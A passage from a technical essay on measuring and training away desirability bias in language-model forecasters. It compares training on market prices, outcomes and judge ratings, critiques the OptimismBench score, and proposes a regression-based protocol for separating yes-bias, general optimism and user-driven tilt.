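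Squared error also doesn't distinguish a wishful model from one whose errors go in both directions. Suppose a model covers 100 unrelated kinds of welcome event, with 267 outcomes for each. If it is trained on the outcomes, its typical forecast is about 3 points off, but some forecasts are too high and others too low, so the average signed error is only about 0.3 points. A model trained on the tilted forecasts has the same Brier score, but its forecasts are 3 points too high for all 100 kinds.

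A developer who wants the lowest Brier score should combine the targets. At the break-even point, an equal mix of forecasts and outcomes has half the squared error of either alone, but it keeps half of the tilt, or 1.5 points. *Advancing Event Forecasting* suggests combining them by rewarding the model for outcomes while penalising forecasts that stray far from the market price, with a smaller penalty when the market has few participants. This may well improve accuracy, but it will pass on part of any tilt in the price.

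### Learning from what people write

Pretraining can expose a model to wishful commentary without anyone choosing it as a target. The same text reports how past events turned out, which gives the model some chance to learn that the commentary was too hopeful. Which influence is stronger is an open question.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) argues that models may absorb the extrapolation bias from financial text, and that people who rate the models' answers may then reinforce it because they extrapolate too. Both stages are plausible, but the argument doesn't show how much each one contributes.

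Training text can also contain human forecasts on the same questions that researchers later use to test the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that comparing a model with a market is circular if the model can repeat the market's probabilities. A close match may then mean that the model copied those probabilities, including any bias in them.

Fine-tuning on explanations written by human forecasters passes on the bias in their final numbers in the same way. It may also pass on the bias in their arguments. A supporter's explanation might dwell on two favorable polls and leave out an unfavorable one. A model trained on many such explanations could learn to select evidence that way, even on questions no supporter answered.

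Many developers instead have a model write the reasoning and use outcomes to decide which examples to keep. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version by Halawi and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than the market's. This method can preserve a bias in the market price, even though it uses outcomes. Suppose a candidate's supporters have pushed the price to 70% when the true chance of winning is 60%, and each of the model's attempts gives a forecast of either 60% or 80%. If the candidate wins, the developer keeps the 80% attempt because it beats the price. If the candidate loses, the developer keeps the 60% attempt. The forecasts kept for training therefore average 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60%, or 72%.

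If the price were correct at 60% and the attempts were 50% and 70%, the same procedure would teach the model to forecast 62%. The model therefore learns the full 10-point tilt, and the selection adds 2 points of overconfidence by favouring bold attempts that happened to be right. The model would learn less of the tilt if its attempts ranged more widely instead of clustering around the price.

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) also fine-tuned models on reasoning traces, and tested them on 2,300 questions. Two 14-billion-parameter models became about as accurate as the much larger GPT-4o. Control versions trained with randomised labels did not improve in the same way, so the gain came from the outcomes and not just from reading more text. For one of the two models, Phi-4, the share of forecasts with an excellent Brier score (below 0.05) rose from 21% to 35.7%,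 and the share with a terrible one (above 0.5) rose from 7.3% to 8.9%. Both increases would be expected if selection favours bold forecasts, although a model that had learned more about the world would also make bolder forecasts.

### Rewarding a model for matching prices

Reinforcement learning lets a developer reward each forecast directly. The case for using prices as the reward comes mainly from *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford dissertation posted in June 2026. The dissertation first measured how much random outcomes hinder training, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, received more reward the closer its answer was to the correct one. For a second copy, each correct answer was randomly replaced with 100 or 0, so that 60 became 100 in 60% of cases. A third copy received reward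 only for using the right format.

The copy trained on true answers solved about 75% of the problems. The copy trained on coin flips solved about 65% after 512 training problems, no better than the 67.5% solved by the copy rewarded only for format. This fits the formula, since luck is unlikely to average out over a few hundred varied problems.

The dissertation then took the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions and gave models a short news summary for each. Forecasts closer to the current price received a higher reward. On the last 128 questions, the smallest model's score rose from −1.66 to −0.42, where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62.

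However, these scores also measure closeness to the price. If a price was 70% and the true chance 60%, a model that answered 60% would score worse than one that copied the inflated price. The experiment shows that models can quickly learn to match markets, but not whether they became better at forecasting events or learned the market's bias.

The comparison with outcomes is also weak. In the dissertation's outcome experiment, models answered 50% to every question. But the questions came from Manifold and Metaculus, another forecasting site, and the models had to look up information in old versions of Wikipedia articles instead of receiving a summary. Any of these differences could have contributed to the failure. According to a note added in October 2026, the outcome experiments also used a reward adjustment that damages calibration, which weakens their results.

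### Rewarding a model for being right

That adjustment is part of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average of a model's own attempts at a question. The standard version also divides each answer's distance from that average by the standard deviation of the scores. This division can work well in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but with it a model trained on outcomes is no longer guaranteed to learn *p*.

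*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated this with 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. Standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available, and the average calibration error was 24 percentage points. Without the division, the error was 0.2 points. Both versions picked the more likely answer equally often, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

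The distortion arises because scores vary more when the less likely outcome occurs. If a model's forecasts are scattered around 60%, a "no" separates their scores more widely than a "yes" does. Dividing by the larger spread shrinks the lesson from a "no". Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that the model is then pushed towards. When the forecasts lie close together, their formula simplifies to:

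odds the model moves towards = true odds × odds of its current forecast

If the true chance is 60%, the true odds are 1.5. A model that already forecasts 60% moves towards odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. Once it gets there, it moves towards odds of 1.5 × 2.25 = 3.375, or 77%, and so on up to certainty. This makes the adjustment an unlikely explanation for the dissertation's models, which settled at 50%. The exaggeration affects welcome and unwelcome events alike, so it isn't desirability bias. But it could easily look like optimism in a dataset where most welcome events have a better than even chance.

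Developers have successfully trained several models on outcomes without the division. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 that a language model generated, mostly from news. They showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it could repeat the answer it had already learned. On 1,265 later questions, their 14-billion-parameter model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. *Future-as-Label* trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 from Metaculus, where its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored only 0.239, so the training did more than smooth out random variation between answers.

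A better Brier score doesn't mean that a model has become less wishful, because a model can also raise its score by learning how often questions resolve yes. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, by Thinking Machines and the forecasting company Mantic, describes training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen by that date?" The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. In the previous tournament, only 18.8% of such questions had resolved yes, and a forecaster who answered 18.8% every time would have scored 22.3.

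When so few events happen, a model can improve a lot by lowering all its forecasts. In the regression used earlier to test human forecasters, this would reduce the constant *a* but could leave the slope *b*, the effect of desire, unchanged.

In Turtel and colleagues' test, the market's Brier score was 0.151, which is 0.039 better than the trained model's. A typical tilt of 3 points in every price would worsen the market's score by only 0.0009, less than a fortieth of that lead. Market prices can therefore be clearly more accurate than an outcome-trained model's forecasts and still contain more wishful bias.

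In a simulation, the trained model still made money by betting against those prices. Where the market gave a probability between 40% and 60%, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. If wishful traders had caused the pricing errors, most of the winning bets should have been against outcomes those traders wanted. Turtel and colleagues don't break down the bets this way, but anyone with their data and a list of the outcomes traders wanted could do so.

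Some developers also train models to search for evidence. Even a perfectly trained model learns only the average chance of an event given what it has read, and a better-informed forecaster may give a different chance. Ye and colleagues call this difference the information gap, and they call the model's misuse of the evidence it has the reporting gap. Wishful thinking could widen the information gap by skewing the model's search toward good news, and the reporting gap by making its forecast too optimistic for the evidence it found.

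They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events and had it forecast most of them at several dates before the result. To separate the two gaps, they gave the same articles to the trained and untrained versions. The trained version's Brier score was better by about 0.06, on a scale that runs to 2 because many questions had several possible answers. Articles found by the trained version improved various models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and training on outcomes could correct a wishful reading at that step.

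Forecasting each event at several dates gave 3,965 training examples and worked better than using one date per event (0.626 against 0.668), but it doesn't add new outcomes. If a candidate wins by luck, every training example from that race has the same lucky outcome, so the number of independent outcomes in the break-even formula is still at most 1,028.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B on 2,113 Polymarket questions, hiding market prices and blocking prediction-market websites so that the model couldn't improve by copying traders. On 265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, but the questions were hard because the researchers had dropped those where the market price already put one outcome above 90%. Training reduced the model's average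 calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

Training on outcomes can also mislead a model, depending on which questions it is given and how its answers are rewarded. Chandak and colleagues generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, with names and places as answers instead of yes or no. A model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time, so a correct name is stronger evidence of good reasoning. They found that rewarding only correct answers damaged calibration, while rewarding only the Brier score discouraged the model from trying unlikely answers to hard questions, so they combined the two rewards.

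### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

A developer who can't wait for outcomes can ask people to rate the forecasts instead. Suppose raters subtract (*q* − *p*)² from a forecast's rating for straying from the evidence but add 0.2 × *q* because they enjoy good news. If *p* is 60%, the model earns the highest rating by answering 70%. This is the earlier formula for a hopeful person, with the raters' pleasure in place of the forecaster's. More ratings from the same people wouldn't correct the error, because the ratings are never checked against outcomes.

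*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports the nearest experiment, in which a language model, GLM-5.2, scores a forecaster's work without access to the outcome. It scores the searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probability and the notes that the forecaster carries forward, and gives −1 for serious errors such as invented facts. The paper justifies this scoring partly with a study of 150 attempts at 30 questions, in which forecasters who made reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as those who did not.

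The resulting model had a Brier score of 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, close to the human benchmark of 0.134. The untrained model scored 0.221, and most of the improvement came before the judge was involved, when better note-keeping and fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.162.

Such a judge could reduce wishful thinking, because it is instructed to mark down forecasters who ignore competing scenarios or give a probability without good grounds. But it could also increase wishful thinking if it scored hopeful arguments higher. The paper proves that, on average, its method trains a model the same way as rewarding the final result, but only if the judge's scores are calibrated to that result. *Future-as-Label* also warns that a judge with only the forecaster's information can pass on its own biases.

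The table compares rewards based on prices, outcomes and a judge. Each row uses a different test, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Reward | Model | Before | After | Human or market score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* | Price | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 | Used as the standard |
| Turtel and colleagues | Outcome | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
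| *Future-as-Label* | Outcome | Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.179 | – |
| Ye and colleagues | Outcome | GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 0.626 | – |
| Thinking Machines | Outcome | gpt-oss-120b | 38.6 | 45.8 | – |
| *Belief-State Management* | Judge | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.162 | 0.147 | 0.134 |

(Higher is better for the price experiment and for Thinking Machines, and lower is better for the others.)

These experiments, like those by Afifi and colleagues and by Chandak and colleagues, measure accuracy and, in several cases, the size of calibration errors. None compares signed errors on welcome and unwelcome events. The claim that training on prices passes on a desirability bias and training on outcomes removes it therefore rests on the mathematics and on Bereket and Leskovec's evidence that models can learn true probabilities from outcomes. Nobody has yet trained two copies of a model on the same questions, one on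 prices and one on outcomes, and compared their bias.

### Showing the model a price

A model can also see a market price after training, when a developer includes it in the prompt or the model finds it online. Models rely heavily on this price. When Afifi and colleagues showed it to models, their Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Hiding it worsened the commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075.

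ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, shows entrants the prices on its market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well an entrant would do by submitting those prices unchanged. On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, that entrant would have scored 70.93 in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher.

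Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market's price on the day forecasts were due. This is a stricter standard than the price entrants saw, because it reflects ten more days of news. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The two that came closest to beating it were an AI system called Cassi and the median of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

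It may seem odd that so many systems could see a good answer and still do worse. Suppose the price is *m* and a model moves its forecast away from it by *d*. The expected change in its Brier score is:

change = *d*² − 2*d* × (*p* − *m*)

A negative change is an improvement. If the price is right, *p* − *m* is zero and any move makes the score worse. If the price is wrong, a move improves the score only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the error. For example, when supporters have pushed the price up to 63% and the true chance is 60%, a model improves its score by answering 58% but worsens it by answering 55%. Models that add their own rough judgement to a good price will usually overshoot.

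ForecastBench's own models scored a median of 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.93 scored by simply copying the price. About half of the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0 or 100%, where adjusting the price can raise the score only slightly and a careless adjustment can lower it a lot.

A model can score below the copier and still be less biased than the market. In the same example, a model whose answers scatter by 10 points around the true 60% has an extra squared error of 0.01, while a copy of the 63% price has only 0.0009. The model is much less accurate but has no bias on average, whereas the copier keeps the market's full 3-point bias. Closeness to the price doesn't prove copying either, because, as Dominus points out, a forecast can resemble the price for other reasons, and outside entrants don't publish their prompts.

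A developer can give a model market prices as information without using them as the training target. If the model sees past prices but is rewarded for predicting outcomes, it learns how often events happen at each price. It might learn that contracts on one party priced at 70 cents pay out only 65% of the time, and correct for the difference. Afifi and colleagues trained a model this way in one run, and the average calibration error fell from 9.9 to 6.5 percentage points. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests testing models similarly, by giving them the market data and measuring how much they improve on it.

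### Questions that resolve late or never

Nobody can reward a model today for correctly forecasting whether fusion power will supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2045. A question asked in 2005 about 2025 has a known outcome, but a current model has probably seen that outcome in its training data and can answer from memory. To test its reasoning, developers need events that happened after its training data ends, which usually limits them to a window of months or a year or two. The only available training targets for long-range forecasts are therefore opinions.

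*Advancing Event Forecasting* suggests some ways around this. Developers could use past events that models remember poorly, or invent alternative histories and train on those as well. For unresolved questions, they could use a later market price as the target for an earlier forecast. In the paper's simulation of the space launch, February's price was sometimes a better target than December's price or the final outcome, because by February traders knew whether the test had succeeded.

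A model trained on a later market price learns, on average, the true chance plus whatever bias remains in that price. This helps if traders become more realistic as the event approaches. It won't help much with a question about fusion in 2045, since next year's traders may be just as hopeful as this year's. Where no market exists, the paper suggests using a model's own later forecast, which would pass on the model's own bias instead.

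Training a model on questions that have already resolved can make its forecasts too optimistic, even if no one involved is wishful. Imagine 100 building projects that are all due to finish by December. Sixty will finish on time, 30 of them by June. A developer who collects resolved questions in June will find 30 that resolved yes and none that resolved no, because a project can't miss its deadline before December. A model trained on them would learn that such projects always finish on time, and it would overestimate the chance of any welcome event with a deadline. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

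Training on short-range questions might also improve long-range forecasts. Ye and colleagues found that training at several dates improved the Brier score by 0.072 for events more than 14 days away, but by only 0.017 for events within three days. The benefit may not extend to forecasts decades ahead, however. A model may learn from outcomes to distrust a company's promised launch date without learning to distrust hopeful forecasts about fusion. Wishful thinking may also be stronger on distant questions, since people who make such forecasts rarely have to face the result.

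Some questions never resolve because they have no agreed answer. *Advancing Event Forecasting* gives the example of whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. It proposes training on the answer a model gives to such questions later, when more evidence is available. If people who like the technology write most of that evidence, the answer may be too hopeful, and there will be no recorded outcome to show it.

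## How to measure a tilt toward desirable outcomes in a model

An analyst can ask football fans which team they want to win, but a language model's answer to the same question may have nothing to do with its forecasts. The analyst therefore has to decide which outcomes count as desirable, usually those that most people would welcome or that the user hopes for, and check whether the model's forecasts lean towards them.

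Signed errors on resolved questions show whether a model overrates welcome events. Complement pairs show whether the probabilities it gives for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A desirability swap shows whether its forecast changes when somebody wants a different outcome. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Signed errors on resolved questions

The analysis is the same as for a human forecaster, except that the analyst labels each event as welcome or unwelcome instead of recording what the forecaster wants.

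*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports models' forecasting errors but does not label the events as desirable or undesirable. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. On average, GPT-4o's forecasts were 11.8 percentage points too high, Claude's 7.1 and Gemini's 14.0.

These errors could come from yes-bias. They could also come from overrating the chance of change, since forecasting sites mostly ask whether something new will happen by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. If most of the events were welcome, the errors could also be wishful thinking. Labelling each event as welcome or unwelcome would help narrow this down. If GPT-4o's forecasts were about 12 points too high for both kinds of event, desirability would have no effect. If they were 20 points too high for welcome events and 4 for unwelcome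 ones, desirability would account for 8 points up from that average for welcome events and 8 points down for unwelcome ones.

Even a gap like that can have another cause. Many welcome events, such as a product launch or a peace deal, are planned, while many unwelcome ones are accidents. A model that gives too much weight to announced plans would overestimate the probability of welcome events even if their desirability had no effect on its forecasts. To check for this, the analyst should include plans that most people dislike, such as a strike or a tax rise, and lucky accidents, such as rain after a drought.

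### Complement pairs and OptimismBench

Signed errors require outcomes, which may take months to arrive. Complement pairs give a result immediately.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 175 pairs of forecasting questions, each made up of a question and its opposite. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used about 500 pairs, some from Metaculus and Manifold and the rest from news articles, and had a language model reject any pair whose second question was not a true opposite. Across all their checks, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. Both papers measured how far the two probabilities in a pair were from adding up to 100%, but not whether the total was too high or too low.

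OptimismBench, the benchmark by Cho and Koshiyama, keeps the direction. It has 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, business, work projects, health habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model gives the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, the probability that the student does not pass. The score for each scenario, in percentage points, is:

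score = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They asked each question five to ten times, left out answers of exactly 50%, and averaged the scores over all the scenarios. Fourteen of the 16 models they tested had positive scores.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | +13.1 |
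| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | +9.6 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | +9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | +5.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | +4.2 |
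| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 |

All 16 scores differ from zero by more than chance would explain. In the models the researchers rechecked, the sign of the score stayed the same under different prompts and sampling settings. In a comparison across six languages, scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages.

On 15 further items, the scenario stated the probability, for example that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the average offset was 0.00. The models can evidently handle complements when they have a number to copy. Similarly, people in the card experiments who knew the proportions in a deck reported nearly unbiased probabilities.

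Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with the assistants made from them, which shows what post-training changes.

| Model | Base model's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
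| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Post-training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16 points and raised the scores of all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points. The two larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%, so their scores are less reliable. The direction of the change also doesn't determine an assistant's final score. After post-training, Qwen3-14B scores about zero, but the much larger Qwen3-235B scores +11.2.

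### What the OptimismBench score measures

Removing the brackets from the formula gives:

score = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

This score is only the amount by which the sum of the two answers differs from 100%, so swapping the labels "good" and "bad" doesn't change it. If Cho and Koshiyama had labelled every success as bad and every failure as good, GLM-4.7-flash would still have scored +16.6, and they would have interpreted that score as optimism about outcomes such as students failing their exams.

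The table shows the results for five invented models when the true chance of the good outcome is 60%. The last column gives the tilt towards the good outcome. It is the average of P(good) and 100 − P(bad), which I will call the implied chance, minus 60.

| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Score | Label | Real tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 40% | 0 | Neutral | 0 |
| Coherent optimist | 80% | 20% | 0 | Neutral | +20 |
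| Coherent pessimist | 40% | 60% | 0 | Neutral | −20 |
| Yes-biased | 70% | 50% | +20 | Optimistic | 0 |
| Optimist who leans towards "no" | 70% | 10% | −20 | Pessimistic | +20 |

The paper's example has the same problem. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama score this as −8 and call it pessimistic, although both answers imply that a pass is more likely than not, and the 8 points missing from the total belong to neither outcome.

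In the regression used earlier for human forecasters, the average signed error is *a* + *b* for events the forecaster wants and *a* − *b* for events they don't want, where *a* includes yes-bias and *b* is the effect of desire. The OptimismBench score is the sum of the two errors in a complement pair, which is 2*a*. Because *b* cancels, the score can't detect desirability bias. Exactly one of the two events happens, so the score can be computed without knowing which one.

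Cho and Koshiyama publish the two parts of the score separately for six models, as distances from 50%. Converting these back to probabilities gives the following averages. These averages come from a smaller run, so some scores differ slightly from those above.

| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Score | Implied chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
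| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku counts as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, yet both imply a 47% chance of the good outcome. GPT-5.4 has one of the highest scores but assigns bad outcomes a slightly higher probability than good ones. The scores span 21 points, while the implied chances differ by only 5 points.

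Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge part of this when they describe GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both answers rather than being optimistic in one direction. But they say that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and judges risks almost accurately, which assumes the right answer is 50%. The scenarios are invented and have no right answer, so we can't tell whether an implied chance of 47% is too low or too high.

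The results therefore support a different conclusion from the paper's: most of these models have a yes-bias when they estimate probabilities without a stated base rate, two have a no-bias, and post-training can change this bias by tens of points. Other research has also found biases in both directions. Braun found that language models leaned towards "no" in English, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others.

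The same reading applies to a smaller experiment in which models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Llama 3.3-70B scored −69.6, meaning its two ratings added up to only about 30 out of 100. The paper describes this as caution, but the model recommended neither option strongly.

Even as a measure of yes-bias, the score depends on how the analyst obtains the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not, for 480 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the two in each pair added up to 105.4% on average, which looks like a yes-bias. When the researchers instead calculated them from the model's probability of starting its answer with "yes" or "no", the average sum for the same pairs was 73.6%, which looks like the opposite bias.

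Wording also affects the measurement. In the written answers, the probabilities given to plain statements were about right on average, but those given to statements with "not" were 4.6 points too high. OptimismBench's examples put the "not" in the bad outcome ("does not pass"), so a similar effect would make models look more pessimistic than they are. It could explain a couple of points of the gap between the implied chances in the table. An analyst can avoid the problem by including scenarios in which the good outcome contains the "not", such as a patient who does not relapse.

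An analyst can still use complement pairs to compare two models' optimism, as long as they use the implied chance instead of the sum. Both models are given the same scenarios, so the unknown right answer cancels out. Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so anyone could calculate the implied chance for the Llama and Qwen models before and after post-training.

### Swapping the wanted outcome

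The desirability swap adapts the experiments with farmers and bakers to language models. The evidence stays the same while the prompt changes who wants which outcome, so any change in the forecast comes from the mention of that wish.

In an early study, *The Futures Too Bright*, Liu and Kirshner (2024) found that GPT-4 was too positive when it forecast outcomes for individual people, and less so when the same data described something that wasn't human. GPT-4's ability to build a positive story from qualitative details explained at least part of the bias. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of desirability, though, because a model may also have learned that people and other things succeed at different rates.

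Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, directly varied how desirable an outcome was. They wrote scenarios about a ball drawn from an urn, a hurricane, a football match and a match of quidditch (the sport in the Harry Potter books). Each scenario gave the result of a simulation, such as "the average probability of the Sharks winning is 50%". In some prompts the model answered as a character called Taylor, who might be a die-hard fan of the Sharks, a mild supporter, neutral, or a fan of the other team. Other prompts told the model to imagine itself in the situation, or described the event without a role. They also varied the stated probability (25%, 50% or 75%) and the number of simulations behind it (100 or 10,000), and asked each version ten times.

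Two of the four models showed clear wishful thinking, each in one sport and only when answering as Taylor. The table shows their average forecasts when the stated probability was 50%.

| Model | Match | Taylor badly wants the team to win | Taylor badly wants it to lose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Football | 66.5% | 40.0% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Quidditch | 62.5% | 33.0% | 29.5 |

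GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0 showed no such two-sided pattern, and none of the four models showed it in the urn or hurricane scenarios. The number of simulations made no difference. When the stated probability was 25%, DeepSeek answered 40% for a wanted quidditch win and 16.5% for an unwanted one. At 75%, it answered 82.5% and 26%. The model may have given the 26% for the wrong team, since Taylor's team had a 25% chance of winning.

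A second experiment used only the urn and added six models, including several that reason at length before answering. Some prompts also told the models to consider human biases and to let the character's emotions guide their answers, and one version added that Taylor felt really hopeful. Three models then shifted towards the wanted colour. Claude Opus 3 put the chance of a blue ball at 65.7% when blue would win $10,000 and 35.5% when it would lose that amount. The corresponding figures were 61.5% and 38.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 52.5% and 45.0% for Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking. Mentioning hope also raised three models' forecasts when no money was at stake, so part of the effect came from acting hopeful rather than from wanting a particular colour.

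These results are better evidence of how models play a role than of how they forecast. Die-hard fans are overoptimistic, so a model answering as one should be too. The prompts didn't test whether a model's own forecast changes when a user mentions a wish, which is what someone choosing a forecasting model needs to know. The stated probability also gave the models a number to copy, which removed yes-bias in OptimismBench and could hide desirability bias too. The ten repetitions used the same scenario, so they show how consistently a model answers one prompt but not how it would answer questions about other matches.

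Without an assigned character, models may not show the human pattern. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models, and the models did not reproduce people's motivated reasoning.

Swapping which outcome the user wants is a valid test only if the wish gives no evidence about what will happen. Cho and Koshiyama added sentences such as "The founder has 10 years of industry experience" to their scenarios, which raised forecasts by 13 to 15 points. The increase is a reasonable response to evidence. A user who writes "I've bet $500 on the Sharks" also provides evidence, since people tend to bet on teams they think will win. The prompt should instead say that the user got the team by chance, for example in an office draw with a prize for whoever gets the winning team.

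A swap also doesn't show how a model forecasts welcome events when nobody mentions a wish. A model could overestimate the probability of every peace deal and product launch by 10 percentage points and still give every user the same forecast.

### A protocol that combines the tests

An analyst can run all three tests on one set of questions. The questions should describe real events with uncertain results and give the model some evidence to interpret, but not state a probability. The welcome and unwelcome events should each include both plans and accidents, for the reason given earlier.

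Several people first rate how welcome each event would be, without seeing the model's forecasts or the outcomes. If the raters disagree about an event, such as an election win, it is unsuitable for measuring a general tilt towards good news but ideal for the swap. A language model could do the first round of rating, as long as it isn't the model under test. Spiro used two passes of a language model to sort questions by topic, and the two passes agreed closely.

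The analyst then pairs each question with its opposite and checks that exactly one of the two events must happen. For example, "Will the candidate win?" and "Will the candidate's rival win?" fail this check if a third person is running. In half of the pairs, the question about the desirable outcome should be the one worded with "not".

Each question needs two versions, one in which the user has a stake in the event happening and one in which the user has a stake in it not happening. With two questions per event, this makes four prompts, each run in a new conversation. Every prompt asks for the model's own best forecast without assigning it a character. Running each prompt several times and averaging the answers reduces random variation.

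Once the events resolve, one regression separates the effects:

signed error = *a* + *b* × *D* + *c* × *S* + noise

*D* is +1 if the question is about the outcome that people in general would welcome and −1 if it is about the unwelcome one. *S* is +1 if the user wants the event in the question to happen and −1 if the user wants the opposite. The constant *a* is the yes-bias, *b* is the tilt towards generally welcome outcomes, and *c* is the tilt towards what the user wants.

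The invented results below are averages over 1,000 events, in which the good outcome happened 46% of the time.

| Question asks about | User wants | *D* | *S* | Average forecast | Happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Good outcome | +1 | +1 | 56% | 46% | +10 |
| Good outcome | Bad outcome | +1 | −1 | 52% | 46% | +6 |
| Bad outcome | Bad outcome | −1 | +1 | 54% | 54% | 0 |
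| Bad outcome | Good outcome | −1 | −1 | 50% | 54% | −4 |

The four errors average 3 points, so *a* is 3. The error averages +8 on questions about good outcomes and −2 on questions about bad ones, and *b* is half the difference, or 5. The error averages +5 when the user wants the event and +1 when the user doesn't, and *c* is half that difference, or 2.

The OptimismBench score would be 6 whichever outcome the user wanted, because 56 + 50 and 52 + 54 both equal 106. Removing the yes-bias would reduce this score to zero without changing the other two tilts.

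### How many questions the tests need

The number of events needed to detect a tilt depends on how much the estimates vary from one event to the next:

number of events = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ tilt)²

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt at the usual 5% significance level.

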